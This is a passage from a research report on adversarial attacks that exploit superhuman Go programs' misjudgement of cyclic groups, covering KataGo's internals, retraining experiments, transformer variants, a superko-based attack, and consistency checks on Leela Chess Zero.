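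Pelrine then gave this program a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, practically every time. In the nine-stone game, the program surrounded Pelrine's first stones from the outset, which made the bait slightly harder to set up. By move 141, Pelrine had a ring around the loop, but the ring was still full of gaps. The program could easily have lived inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

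Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noticed that people in a winning position usually shut off every chance of a comeback, while the adversary leaves some open. Before that point, most people are less reliable than the adversary because they have had less practice in keeping a particular program from accidentally wrecking the setup. The attack is evidently a general plan that players can adapt to different programs, rather than an exact sequence of moves.

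### Cost, access and the word "superhuman"

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that people who beat KataGo this way are carrying out a strategy that a KataGo-style program found using 7 to 14% of KataGo's training compute. The commenter compares this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and then claiming to have beaten him. The post's author replies that players have always prepared with computers, friends and books, and that the match score doesn't record where their knowledge came from.

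This argument is mostly about who deserves credit for the win, which is separate from whether KataGo judges the positions correctly. The compute needed to find a mistake doesn't make the mistake any smaller, though it does show that the mistake was well hidden. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. Some of the compute was also unnecessary, since an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

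The need for access limits finding the attack much more than using it. Training the adversary required millions of queries to a copy of KataGo, which anyone can download. Pelrine needed only game records, and beat Leela Zero even though nobody had trained an adversary against it. Someone could therefore develop an attack on a public program and use it on a private one with a similar weakness.

The comparison with human players is uneven because KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next, whereas a professional would notice after a few losses to the attack and start to play differently. Nobody can play a million games against an unchanging professional, so what such a search would find is unknown, and the attack can't show that people are free of comparable blind spots. But it exposes mistakes that a beginner might avoid, which is hard to reconcile with a robust understanding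 of which groups are safe.

The post's title goes further and denies that KataGo is superhuman at all. An earlier version also described Go as "unsolved", but the author changed it after commenters pointed out that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which nobody had claimed for Go. The dispute over "superhuman" is also largely about definitions. Pelrine's games show that the KataGo of 2022 wasn't superhuman if the word means that no human can win. This report uses the word to mean stronger than the best humans in ordinary games, and KataGo still qualifies because players who don't know the attack keep losing to it. The attack therefore doesn't refute the first premise of the argument for robust understanding, but it does cast doubt on the conclusion.

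The post's author was most surprised that KataGo had failed on liberties and the difference between live and dead groups, which are among the first things a Go player learns. The author had been "utterly certain" that programs of this kind would learn these ideas robustly. Wu suspects that KataGo's network learned a way of counting liberties that works for almost every group but fails when a large group loops back on itself.

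## KataGo: why the network misjudges cyclic groups

The adversary's games can't confirm Wu's suspicion about liberties on their own, because the captured groups are unusual in several ways. They are very large, surround enemy stones that look dead, and come up in positions that ordinary play rarely produces. To isolate the effect of the loop, both Wang and colleagues and Wu compared positions where a group closes into a loop with positions where nearly the same group doesn't.

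### Breaking the loop

Wang and colleagues made minimal pairs of positions by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone to the next point. They built the first pair by hand, with few moves available and little happening elsewhere on the board. Closing or breaking the loop in this pair does not change the score, any stone's liberty count, which groups are alive, or the best next moves. The second pair comes from a game a team member played against KataGo. Recolouring one stone in it changes the score by at most one point and does not change the winner.

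In both pairs, the large group is dead whether or not it forms a loop, so a sound evaluation would be about the same for the two boards in each pair. Many KataGo networks evaluated them very differently. The size of the group and the strangeness of the position can't explain the difference, since the two boards have these in common. But the researchers picked these positions by hand, so the pairs don't show how often closing a loop misleads the network.

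Wu reported the same effect across many positions in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The post's author doubted that loops were the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems where a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported the loop explanation, since KataGo fails on such groups only when there is a large loop. The errors appeared whether most of the liberties were outside the loop or shared with the stones inside it.

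Breaking a loop might also let the enclosed stones escape, which would change the game. To avoid this, Wu used a crosscut, in which two stones of each colour sit at opposite corners of a small square:

```
  X O
  O X
```

The black stones touch only diagonally here, which breaks Black's loop. The white stones also touch only diagonally, so the white group inside is still cut off from the white stones outside. In Wu's edited positions, KataGo's error disappeared when the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, even though the inner group was still surrounded.

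In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the network had generalised wrongly without having reverse-engineered it. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" and then described the evidence. Wu had added and removed connections, eyes and liberties one at a time, using KataGo's ownership predictions to see which groups the network predicted would survive. The large error appeared when a new connection closed a loop, but not when Wu only surrounded a group or changed the life and death of its neighbours without affecting the correct result.

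KataGo may misjudge a loop even if it isn't fully closed. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the network misjudged a loop with one stone missing, and they suggest it probably still treated the group as a loop. That would make sense if the network, like Go players, treats stones as connected when the opponent can't profitably cut them apart. This definition of connection would be slightly broader than the rulebook's.

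### What changes inside the network

To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared activations in nine checkpoints of the 40-block KataGo network. One was the checkpoint they had attacked, four were older and four newer, at roughly equal intervals of training. In response to the attack, Wu had included some games that started from cyclic positions in the training of the two newest. They ran each checkpoint, without search, on the position from the team member's game and recorded its activations at each layer.

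For each layer *l*, they measured how far a checkpoint's activations **z**′ had moved from the attacked network's activations **z**:

$$D_l = \frac{\max_i |z'^{\,l}_i - z^{\,l}_i|}{\max_i |z^{\,l}_i|}.$$

The division is necessary because activations grow larger through the network, so a difference that is large in an early layer may be negligible in a late one. All the checkpoints were similar up to about layer 11. The newest then began to diverge, clearly from about layer 16 and sharply around layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged the activations within each channel, both retrained networks diverged from the others after layer 21. A comparable amount of ordinary training had changed the activations much less. The researchers concluded that the misjudgement probably occurs in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21.

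They then looked at individual channels. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed between the attacked network and the newest one at every point of the board. The clearest were two that the team labelled M4 and K15. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the attacked network fixed and compared a closed loop with a broken one. They repeated this comparison with four pairs of positions:

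| Pair | State of the large group | Channels M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, loop closed or broken | dead | clear difference |
| From a team member's game, loop closed or broken | dead | clear difference |
| Based on an adversary's game, loop closed or one stone short | alive | fainter but visible difference |
| Control, loop already broken on both boards | same on both boards | nothing unusual |

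The control pair comes from the same game as the third pair. The researchers again moved one stone, but an enemy stone had already broken the loop elsewhere, so the move could not open or close it. If M4 and K15 reacted to any small change in that area, they should have reacted here too.

The channels therefore respond to something that changes when a loop closes, though not necessarily to the loop itself. Wang and colleagues warn that M4 and K15 may not be the root cause, because larger differences between the networks appear several layers earlier. They describe the channels as the part of the network most affected by the problem and a possible place to intervene.

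M4 and K15 might simply carry the network's estimate of who is winning. The researchers kept the true state of the game the same within each pair, but the network's evaluation changed in the first two pairs, so any channel carrying it would change too. That would also explain why the signs of the activations depend on whose turn it is, and why the difference is fainter when the group is alive anyway. The evaluation presumably stayed about the same in the control pair.

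The difference spreads over the whole board, which also fits this reading. Global pooling, as Wu designed it, adds the same amount to every point of a channel, which would produce a board-wide change like the one in M4 and K15. One test would be to take an ordinary group with no loop and change one stone that decides whether it lives. If M4 and K15 changed just as much, they would not be specific to loops.

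### Counting by passing messages

Wu noticed the problem before anyone exploited it. According to a post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu tested Leela Zero and other programs in about 2020 or 2021. These programs were trained separately but made the same errors as KataGo, so Wu looked for a cause in what they had in common, their use of convolutional networks.

A 3×3 convolution can move information only one point at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. But liberties belong to a whole group, which may stretch across the board. A natural way to count them would be to pass partial totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and three more lie to the east, the total passed west is four. Other channels could carry totals in the other directions, and the network could add up the totals arriving at each stone.

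Let ℓ(*s*) be the number of empty points next to stone *s*. The total that stone *s* passes to its neighbour *u* is then

$$m_{s \to u} = \ell(s) + \sum_{w \ne u} m_{w \to s},$$

where *w* runs over the other stones of the same colour next to *s*. The condition *w* ≠ *u* stops a total from going straight back where it came from. If the group has branches but no loops, every path ends somewhere and the totals settle. In a loop, the path has no end, and the same liberties can come round again and again.

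The correct count is the size of a set,

$$\Big|\bigcup_{s \in G} L(s)\Big|,$$

where *G* is the group and *L*(*s*) is the set of empty points next to stone *s*. A set contains each point only once, however many stones touch it. In the small ring at the start, for example, the empty point inside touches three black stones. Adding up each stone's empty neighbours gives four liberties, although the group has only two. Wu's version of the recursive count includes a penalty for such shared points, but the penalty doesn't help when a total travels all the way round a large loop.

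Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to record the points already visited. The code is shorter, needs less memory and works unless the points form a loop. Wu suspects that training similarly favoured the simpler count because the correct one needs extra memory during the computation.

### A ring of twenty stones

An idealised group of 20 stones, each with one liberty that no other stone touches, illustrates this. At the start, no stone has received a total from its neighbours. In each round, every stone adds its own liberty to the last total it received from the left and passes the sum to the right. It does the same in the other direction.

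If the stones form a line, stone *k* eventually receives *k* − 1 liberties from the left and 20 − *k* from the right. With its own, the total is always 20. In a ring, the total from each side grows by one in every round, so after *t* rounds each stone has

$$1 + 2t$$

liberties. After 19 rounds, when even the end stones of the line have the right total, every stone in the ring has 39:

| Rounds | End stone of the line | Tenth stone of the line | Any stone in the ring |
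|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 81 |

Stopping after ten rounds would nearly fix the ring, but it would leave the end stones of the line with only 11. A longer ring would need more rounds, so no fixed stopping point works for every shape.

The example shows how such a count fails, but it doesn't measure what KataGo does. Each layer of the real network has its own weights, so the network doesn't have to repeat the same addition 40 times, and later layers could limit or ignore the total. Global pooling also combines information from the whole board at once, instead of passing it one point at a time. If one channel marked only the liberties of a single group, its average over the board would count each liberty once, even if the group formed a loop. But a channel usually covers all the groups, so the average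 would mix their liberties together.

Wu has some evidence that information travels along groups in steps. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* describes smaller networks that Wu trained with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a large group had one or two eyes at one end, these networks correctly predicted that nearby stones would survive. Further along the group, the effect of the eyes died out and the networks no longer predicted survival with certainty, although stones in one group always live or die together. This supports the idea that the network passes messages, but it doesn't show that the network adds them up twice in a loop.

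### Why ordinary training left the error in place

Small loops are common in Go, such as the ring of stones around a single-point eye. Wu thinks networks handle these well because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, and because recognising eyes is useful in almost every game.

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for some other reason. Wu knows of a notable case in professional tournaments and leagues only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. A network that counts incorrectly on large loops would therefore still get the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases.

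Even the rare examples don't always expose the error, because a group in a loop is often alive anyway, as Wu points out in *Ars Technica article about go*, another forum thread. The network then predicts the right result despite its faulty count, so training doesn't correct the count. If a large loop came up in one game in 1,000 and the group survived in half of those games, only one game in 2,000 would penalise the error. Self-play may make such examples even rarer, since two copies that both evaluate a loop as safe will seldom try to capture it.

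### What the liberty counts in the input rule out

KataGo's input marks liberty counts only for stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network must compute whether any other group has four or fourteen. The difference can decide a capturing race, in which two groups try to capture each other and the first to run out of liberties is captured. If a looped group has five liberties and its opponent has eight, a network that counted 15 for the loop would judge a lost race to be won. The liberty hypothesis is therefore consistent with KataGo's input while the adversary is still setting its trap.

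Near the end of the trap, the group has few liberties left and the input marks them correctly, yet KataGo often remains confident until one move before the capture. A wrong liberty count can't easily explain this unless the network gives the marks too little weight. The network might also detect that the group has two or three liberties but wrongly predict that the opponent can't fill them.

Wang and colleagues mention an older weakness that helps to separate these possibilities. Go programs sometimes failed to detect that they could capture, or were about to lose, a very large group on the next move. The liberty marks in KataGo's input reduced this problem but didn't protect KataGo from errors on loops. Wu found that these errors were much like those of Leela Zero, which has no such marks. The problem with loops therefore probably involves more than the number of liberties.

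KataGo's network also misjudges large groups that don't form loops. The adversary's cruder early attacks more often targeted these ordinary groups. KataGo often filled one of such a group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. The network's input had marked both liberties, so the network presumably failed to predict the result of its own move.

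### Liberties or eyes

When Du and colleagues proposed studying liberty counting next, Wu advised them to start with eyes, because strong players rarely care about the literal number of liberties. They count the moves the opponent would need to capture a group. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a connecting move before filling one of them, the capture takes three moves. That number can also depend on a ko, or on which enemy group is involved in the race. A researcher who looked for a channel with the literal count might therefore find nothing, even if the network handled races well.

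Eyes are simpler than liberties because the network only has to distinguish groups with none, one, or at least two. In the training games, a group with two eyes almost always survives, whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice should rate the group as almost certainly safe. Overcounting liberties has a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties but no eyes still dies if every enemy group around it is permanently alive. KataGo's estimates of above 99% fit an error in counting eyes better than an error in counting liberties.

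Suppose the ring of 20 stones has a single eye, next to one stone, and the network passes a count of eyes around the ring in both directions. After ten rounds, the stone on the opposite side has received the same eye from both sides and has a total of two. At that point, the liberty count is 21 instead of 20, which would hardly matter in most positions, but the extra eye makes a group that the opponent may be able to capture look permanently safe.

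Wu's forum post is consistent with both versions. It describes a network that in effect follows a group in every direction, "counting eyes and/or liberties", until it reaches the ends. Either count would go wrong in a loop, because a loop has no ends.

Another rule that players use to judge eyes fails for groups that form loops. Wu explains in the interview with Go Magic that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A false eye doesn't help the group survive, because the stones around it are not securely connected. The opponent can threaten to capture some of them, which forces the owner to fill the eye to save them.

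A two-headed dragon is a group with two eyes that both look false by this rule. But the stones on either side of each eye are connected through the rest of the loop, so the opponent can't capture one part separately. Both eyes are therefore real, and the group is alive. People also find this shape confusing at first, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

A network that relied on the diagonal rule would misjudge a two-headed dragon as dead, whereas double counting would make a loop look too safe. Both kinds of error seem to occur. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a forum thread about the attack, notes that misjudging loops can make a win look like a loss or a loss look like a win. So double counting can't be the full explanation, unless the errors in the other direction come from misjudging neighbouring groups. The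 network may have learned several shortcuts that all assume a group doesn't loop back on itself.

### How well supported the explanation is

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that loops are hard for convolutional networks and too rare in their training data. Wu was more cautious about the specific idea of a recursive count, and offered it "without explicit evidence or confirmation". The minimal pairs support the general explanation because they show that the loop matters. They are much weaker evidence of what the network counts, since a fault in counting liberties, counting eyes or judging connections could produce the same change in evaluation.

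The way later networks improved also fits more than one explanation. After Wu added cyclic positions to KataGo's training, the networks learned them gradually, according to posts in the same forum thread. About 21 networks into this training, they could handle many basic cases but were only starting to find the right move when the loop had a larger eye space. Wu points out that the network must learn to judge the final steps of a capture before its search can find the moves that lead there. Gradual improvement would therefore be likely even if the original error had one cause. It could also mean that the error had more than one cause, since correcting a single faulty count might be expected to improve play on all loops together.

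*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on 3×3 convolutions, is also vulnerable, so the weakness doesn't require the one-point-at-a-time limit of convolutions. Wu had said that a transformer might do better or worse. Rare training examples could still be the main cause in both designs.

By March 2026, Wu described the cause as less certain, saying in the interview with Go Magic that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake. Wu still attributed it partly to the rarity of cyclic groups in training and partly to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops.

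No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the error step by step through KataGo's network. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) examines a related difficulty in a Go program based on a language model, using 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move gives atari in one but not in the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It was also less accurate on larger groups. Keeping track of large groups is evidently also hard for this very different kind of model, but the tests don't show how it reaches its answers.

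Researchers could test more directly whether KataGo counts the same eye twice in a cyclic group. They could train a probe to count eyes in ordinary groups, then apply it to loops with exactly one eye. If the probe's count rose from one to two when the loop closed, they could replace the relevant activations with those from the broken loop and see whether KataGo's ownership prediction also changed. If the count stayed at one while KataGo still predicted that the group would survive, double-counting would be a less likely cause of the error.

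## KataGo: attempts to train the weakness away

If KataGo misjudged cyclic groups mainly because it had seen so few of them, adding more to its training should help. A harder test is whether the improvement carries over to loops whose size, position and contents differ from the examples, as it should if the network has learned the general concept. If it has learned only the examples, it will start losing again once someone trains an adversary to find a different kind of loop.

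### Cyclic positions in KataGo's own training

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 0.08%, or one game in 1,250. It grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added other kinds of loops that online players had found. By Wu's estimate, fewer than one natural game in 1,000 contains a large loop that isn't already safe, so even the first 0.08% probably raised the number of such games by at least 80%.

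The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues resumed its training against a retrained KataGo network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, later attacked the strongest networks from December 2023 and May 2024. In February 2024, Wu added positions from their attacks on the December network to KataGo's training data, so the May network's training included them.

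| KataGo network | Months of training on cyclic positions | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 12 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 17 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

Each row has a different adversary. The first share is 10% rather than the 14% given earlier because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The shares matter because anyone with enough compute could train a second KataGo, which would win half its games against the first. That would take 100% of KataGo's training compute, so an attack is informative only if it takes much less.

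Each win rate comes from training one adversary, so it is a minimum estimate of how often that network can be beaten. A longer or luckier training run against the May 2023 network might have won more than 47% of games. The rise in win rates after May 2023 therefore doesn't show that further training made KataGo more vulnerable.

The compute shares include every earlier stage of the adversary's training, and the last stage could take very little compute. Training the adversary that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network took 3,378 V100 GPU-days. Training it further to beat the May 2024 network took another 293, or about 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that network. The new adversary's loops are oblong and larger than the original ones.

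### A defence that amateurs manage

Even strong players lose some games, so Tseng and colleagues needed a way to decide which losses count as a failure of robustness. They call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not do much better by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses when the person steps in, but the person gets no hindsight.

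The person must also improve the result consistently and on purpose. This excludes accidental defences like the early KataGo network's needless safety moves. A player who learned that such moves were unnecessary would stop making them and lose the protection.

None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested is human-robust. In the typical cyclic attacks they show, the adversary's stones inside the loop have few liberties and can't be defended. A person in KataGo's place could capture them before the loop is in danger, and the researchers say an amateur would almost always do this correctly. The same plan works for square or oblong loops, and for large or small groups inside them. KataGo's retraining evidently didn't give it such a general defence.

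### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu wanted KataGo to stay as strong as possible in ordinary games, so cyclic positions could only be a small part of its training. Tseng and colleagues gave priority to robustness and ran their own version of the experiment, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary. Each round had two stages:

1. The victim trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
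2. The adversary trained against the improved victim until it won most games at a set number of visits or used up its compute budget.

This method needs no hand-written positions and trains the victim against a new attack in every round. After nine rounds, the victim had trained against a much wider range of loops than the original adversary produced.

The defence worked within each round. With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly apart from their one trick. It also stayed vulnerable when it had almost no search.

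In most rounds the adversary then found a way to win again. It did poorly in three of the nine, which made those victims look more robust. But the adversary from the last round beat every victim in the series, including those three, even when they had many visits. The three adversaries that did poorly had probably got stuck during training, so their failure was not good evidence that the victims had learned to judge loops.

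Against the final victim, the last adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as the victim's, which includes the compute for the earlier adversaries the victim had learned from. Every adversary in the series captured a cyclic group. They differed in the loop's size and location and especially in the stones inside it, and the last one tended to use a very small inner group. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and would find the attacks about equally easy to stop.

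The adversaries could also still beat earlier victims without continued practice against them. They played so many games that each round's games had dropped out of their training data before the next round ended. Each victim's training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so it kept practising its old defences, but these did not reliably stop the next attack.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the final victim. They started it from an early checkpoint of the original attack, before it had begun to target loops, and gave it no access to the victims from earlier rounds. It still learned to capture loops, but elongated ones with many stones left in atari. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute.

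This adversary did much worse when the victim searched more. Raising the victim's visits from 256 to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train a successful attack, and at 4,096 visits the finished adversary won only 4% of its games. A third adversary, which started from the finished original, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed at high visit counts. High visit counts had not stopped the original adversary from beating the 2022 network. So the nine rounds did make the victim harder to beat when it searches deeply, though the last adversary in the series could still do so.

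The added protection made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a difference of about 115 Elo points, which is much too small to bring the victim down to human level.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to stop them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, and the harder part is finding enough different attacks. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection might make a Go program fully robust. Nine rounds weren't enough, and the experiment doesn't show how many would be.

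### Networks that don't rely on convolutions

More examples may not help enough if the network's design makes loops hard to represent. Wu had suspected that the problem lay in convolutions, which pass information across the board one point at a time. In a transformer, any part of the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues used a training method similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, which they trained from scratch on its own games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

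With 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a version of the original adversary that the team had fine-tuned against it. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer before, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11, so its errors don't depend on the long distances of a full-sized board.

Training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days, including the original run, which is 4.7 times the 563 used to train the transformer it attacked. The fine-tuning alone took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. KataGo's networks have been trained for tens of thousands of GPU-days, so the result doesn't show how well a transformer trained on that scale would resist this kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge loops correctly.

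Since a network without convolutions has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore anything unusual. One of the professional games gives this some support. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Ryan Li played the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that earlier Go programs were known to handle badly. KataGo had learned to handle it from hand-made training positions, but the transformer, which was trained without them, made several mistakes.

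Networks that combine convolutional and transformer blocks have done better against known attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), one such network reduced the adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% in tests based on 24 games with loops from Wang and colleagues' attack. It also recognised ladders in human games more accurately (80.01% compared with 59.15%), so it probably combines information from distant parts of the board better in general.

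That is a substantial improvement, but the games came from an attack on a different network. KataGo's retrained networks also did very well against the original adversary, until the researchers trained a new adversary against them. A comparable test of the mixed design would need an adversary trained to beat it.

### Two stones as a gift

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on KataGo that doesn't involve loops. To encourage exploration, they again started from the early checkpoint that did not yet target loops, then trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which they estimate the network becomes superhuman. The attack used 6% as much compute as KataGo's training.

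The adversary wins because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, in a pattern Go players call "sending two, returning one". The position below is a simple version in the lower left corner of a larger board. X is Black, the adversary, and O is White, KataGo. White's outer stones are safe.

```
    A B C D E
 5  O O O . .
 4  X X O . .
 3  . X O . .
 2  X X O O .
 1  . O . O .
```

Black's group has an eye at A3 and one other liberty, at A1. It is dead, because White can capture it by playing C1, A1 and A3 in turn, and Black can't prevent this. White therefore has no need to play here at all. But suppose White plays A1 immediately:

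1. White's move at A1 puts Black's group in atari. It also leaves the white stones at A1 and B1 with a single liberty, C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. White now wants to play B1, which would capture the black stone at C1. But this would leave a white stone at B1 with A1 and C1 empty, exactly as before White's first move. The rule against recreating an earlier position, known as superko, forbids it.
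4. White has to play somewhere else. Black plays B1 and now has two separate eyes, at A1 and A3, so the dead group has come back to life.

White could still retake after step 3 by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. Without such a threat, one careless move has saved a whole group. White had nothing to gain from the first move, because retaking immediately, even if the rules allowed it, would only restore the original position.

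The same shape is harmless if the stones are played in a different order. If White had played A1 first and B1 second, retaking at B1 would create a position that had never occurred, and the rule would allow it. Wu made this point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the team's experiments. Such shapes come up fairly often in real games without superko making any difference, and in more than 99.9% of positions the exact version of the rule doesn't affect the best move.

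Wu then examined the network's outputs for the positions in the attack and found that its predictions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised too far from the many cases where the shape is harmless. KataGo's input marks moves that superko currently forbids. But when White considers A1 in the example, the forbidden move is still two moves away, so the network would have to predict that the rule will apply.

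The change in the rules reverses the correct evaluation, but the network's evaluation stays the same. The minimal pairs with loops showed the opposite error, in which the network's evaluation changed although the correct one did not. In both cases, the network seems to have learned a pattern that holds in almost every game without learning the exception.

The gift attack is easier to stop with search because the mistake is only two or three moves deep and the search applies the superko rule exactly. Its win rate falls faster than that of the cyclic attacks as KataGo gets more visits. But the gift attack worked against a network that had already had a year of training on loops, so removing one weakness doesn't make the program robust.

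### The state of the problem in 2026

Go Magic published its interview with Wu on 23 March 2026, adapted from a podcast that may have been recorded some time earlier. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has seen many more examples. But Wu calls the problem "still unsolved" from a research perspective, since no one knows how to make a network reliable on loops in general.

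Wu's explanation is that there are too many combinations to cover. According to the interview in Go Magic, a capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are and whether there is a ko, and it sometimes involves three or four groups. Adding a loop creates a new version of each case. However many examples Wu adds, some combination with a large enough loop will still defeat the network.

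Retraining improved KataGo's play beyond the exact positions Wu added. The hand-written positions were enough to stop the original adversary, which could vary its play from game to game. The attack's total compute rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original to 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network. Retraining also changed the network's internal processing, including the two channels at layer 26 that respond when a loop closes.

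KataGo has learned more about loops from the added examples, but its knowledge is still less general than a beginner's. Its remaining failures may not mean that it lacks the concept of a loop, since capturing races are difficult even without loops, and a player can understand a concept and still misjudge a complicated case. However, the new attacks lead to positions that amateurs don't find hard, which weakens this explanation.

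KataGo's networks have changed since Tseng and colleagues' experiments. Its training site announced a much larger network in April 2026, and the site's list of updates doesn't mention cyclic positions. According to *Transformers are here*, a post by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo then released transformer-based networks in the summer of 2026, which misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary, so their vulnerability is unknown. The failure of the earlier, much smaller transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

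A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how large the weakness was relative to KataGo's ordinary strength. Lantz recounts in *Go Lives* that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Shin won by careful, accurate play, including a long opening sequence he had learned in advance. Pelrine, an amateur, had used the cyclic attack to beat a program based on an older KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start. The programs and conditions differed, but no plausible difference in ordinary skill could explain the gap between the two results.

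Tseng and colleagues suggest approaches besides collecting more attacks. A program could train against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself, which might lead it to discover loops on its own. Or it could keep learning while it is under attack, so that an adversary would no longer have a fixed network to train against.

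## Chess systems tested on unusual positions and hostile move sequences

Most of the probing studies examined chess networks, while the cyclic attack works against Go programs. A chess engine might judge unusual positions more reliably than KataGo does. Nobody appears to have trained an opponent that beats a leading chess engine, but researchers have found other failures in chess systems, including some in positions from master games.

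### Contradictions in Leela's evaluations

A superhuman engine's evaluations are hard to check because people can't say with certainty what the right ones are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided this problem by looking for evaluations that can't all be right. Each of their checks has the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big),$$

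where *f* is the engine's evaluation. If the positions *x* stand in the relation *P*, for example because one is a mirror image of the other, the correct evaluations must stand in the relation *Q*, for example by being equal. When an engine breaks such a rule, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play:

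- **Mirrored positions:** if White and Black swap setups, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- **Board transformations:** without pawns or castling, no direction on the board is special, so rotating or reflecting the position should change nothing.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves:** an evaluation assumes best play, so it should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.

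The researchers tested the board transformations on 200,000 randomly generated positions with the same four pieces on each side. They compared seven rotations and reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 can separate an even position from a clear advantage.

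| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some matter. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move lets White checkmate.

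Search removes most of these contradictions. When Leela used its network with a single visit, 3.2% of its recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. The share fell to 0.03% with 400 visits and to below 0.01% with 3,200. The single-visit figure is the most relevant to the probing studies, which mostly examined networks without search.

Fluri and colleagues found more failures with a directed search than with random sampling. They started with 1,000 random pawnless boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes, repeating the process for up to 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the directed search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%.

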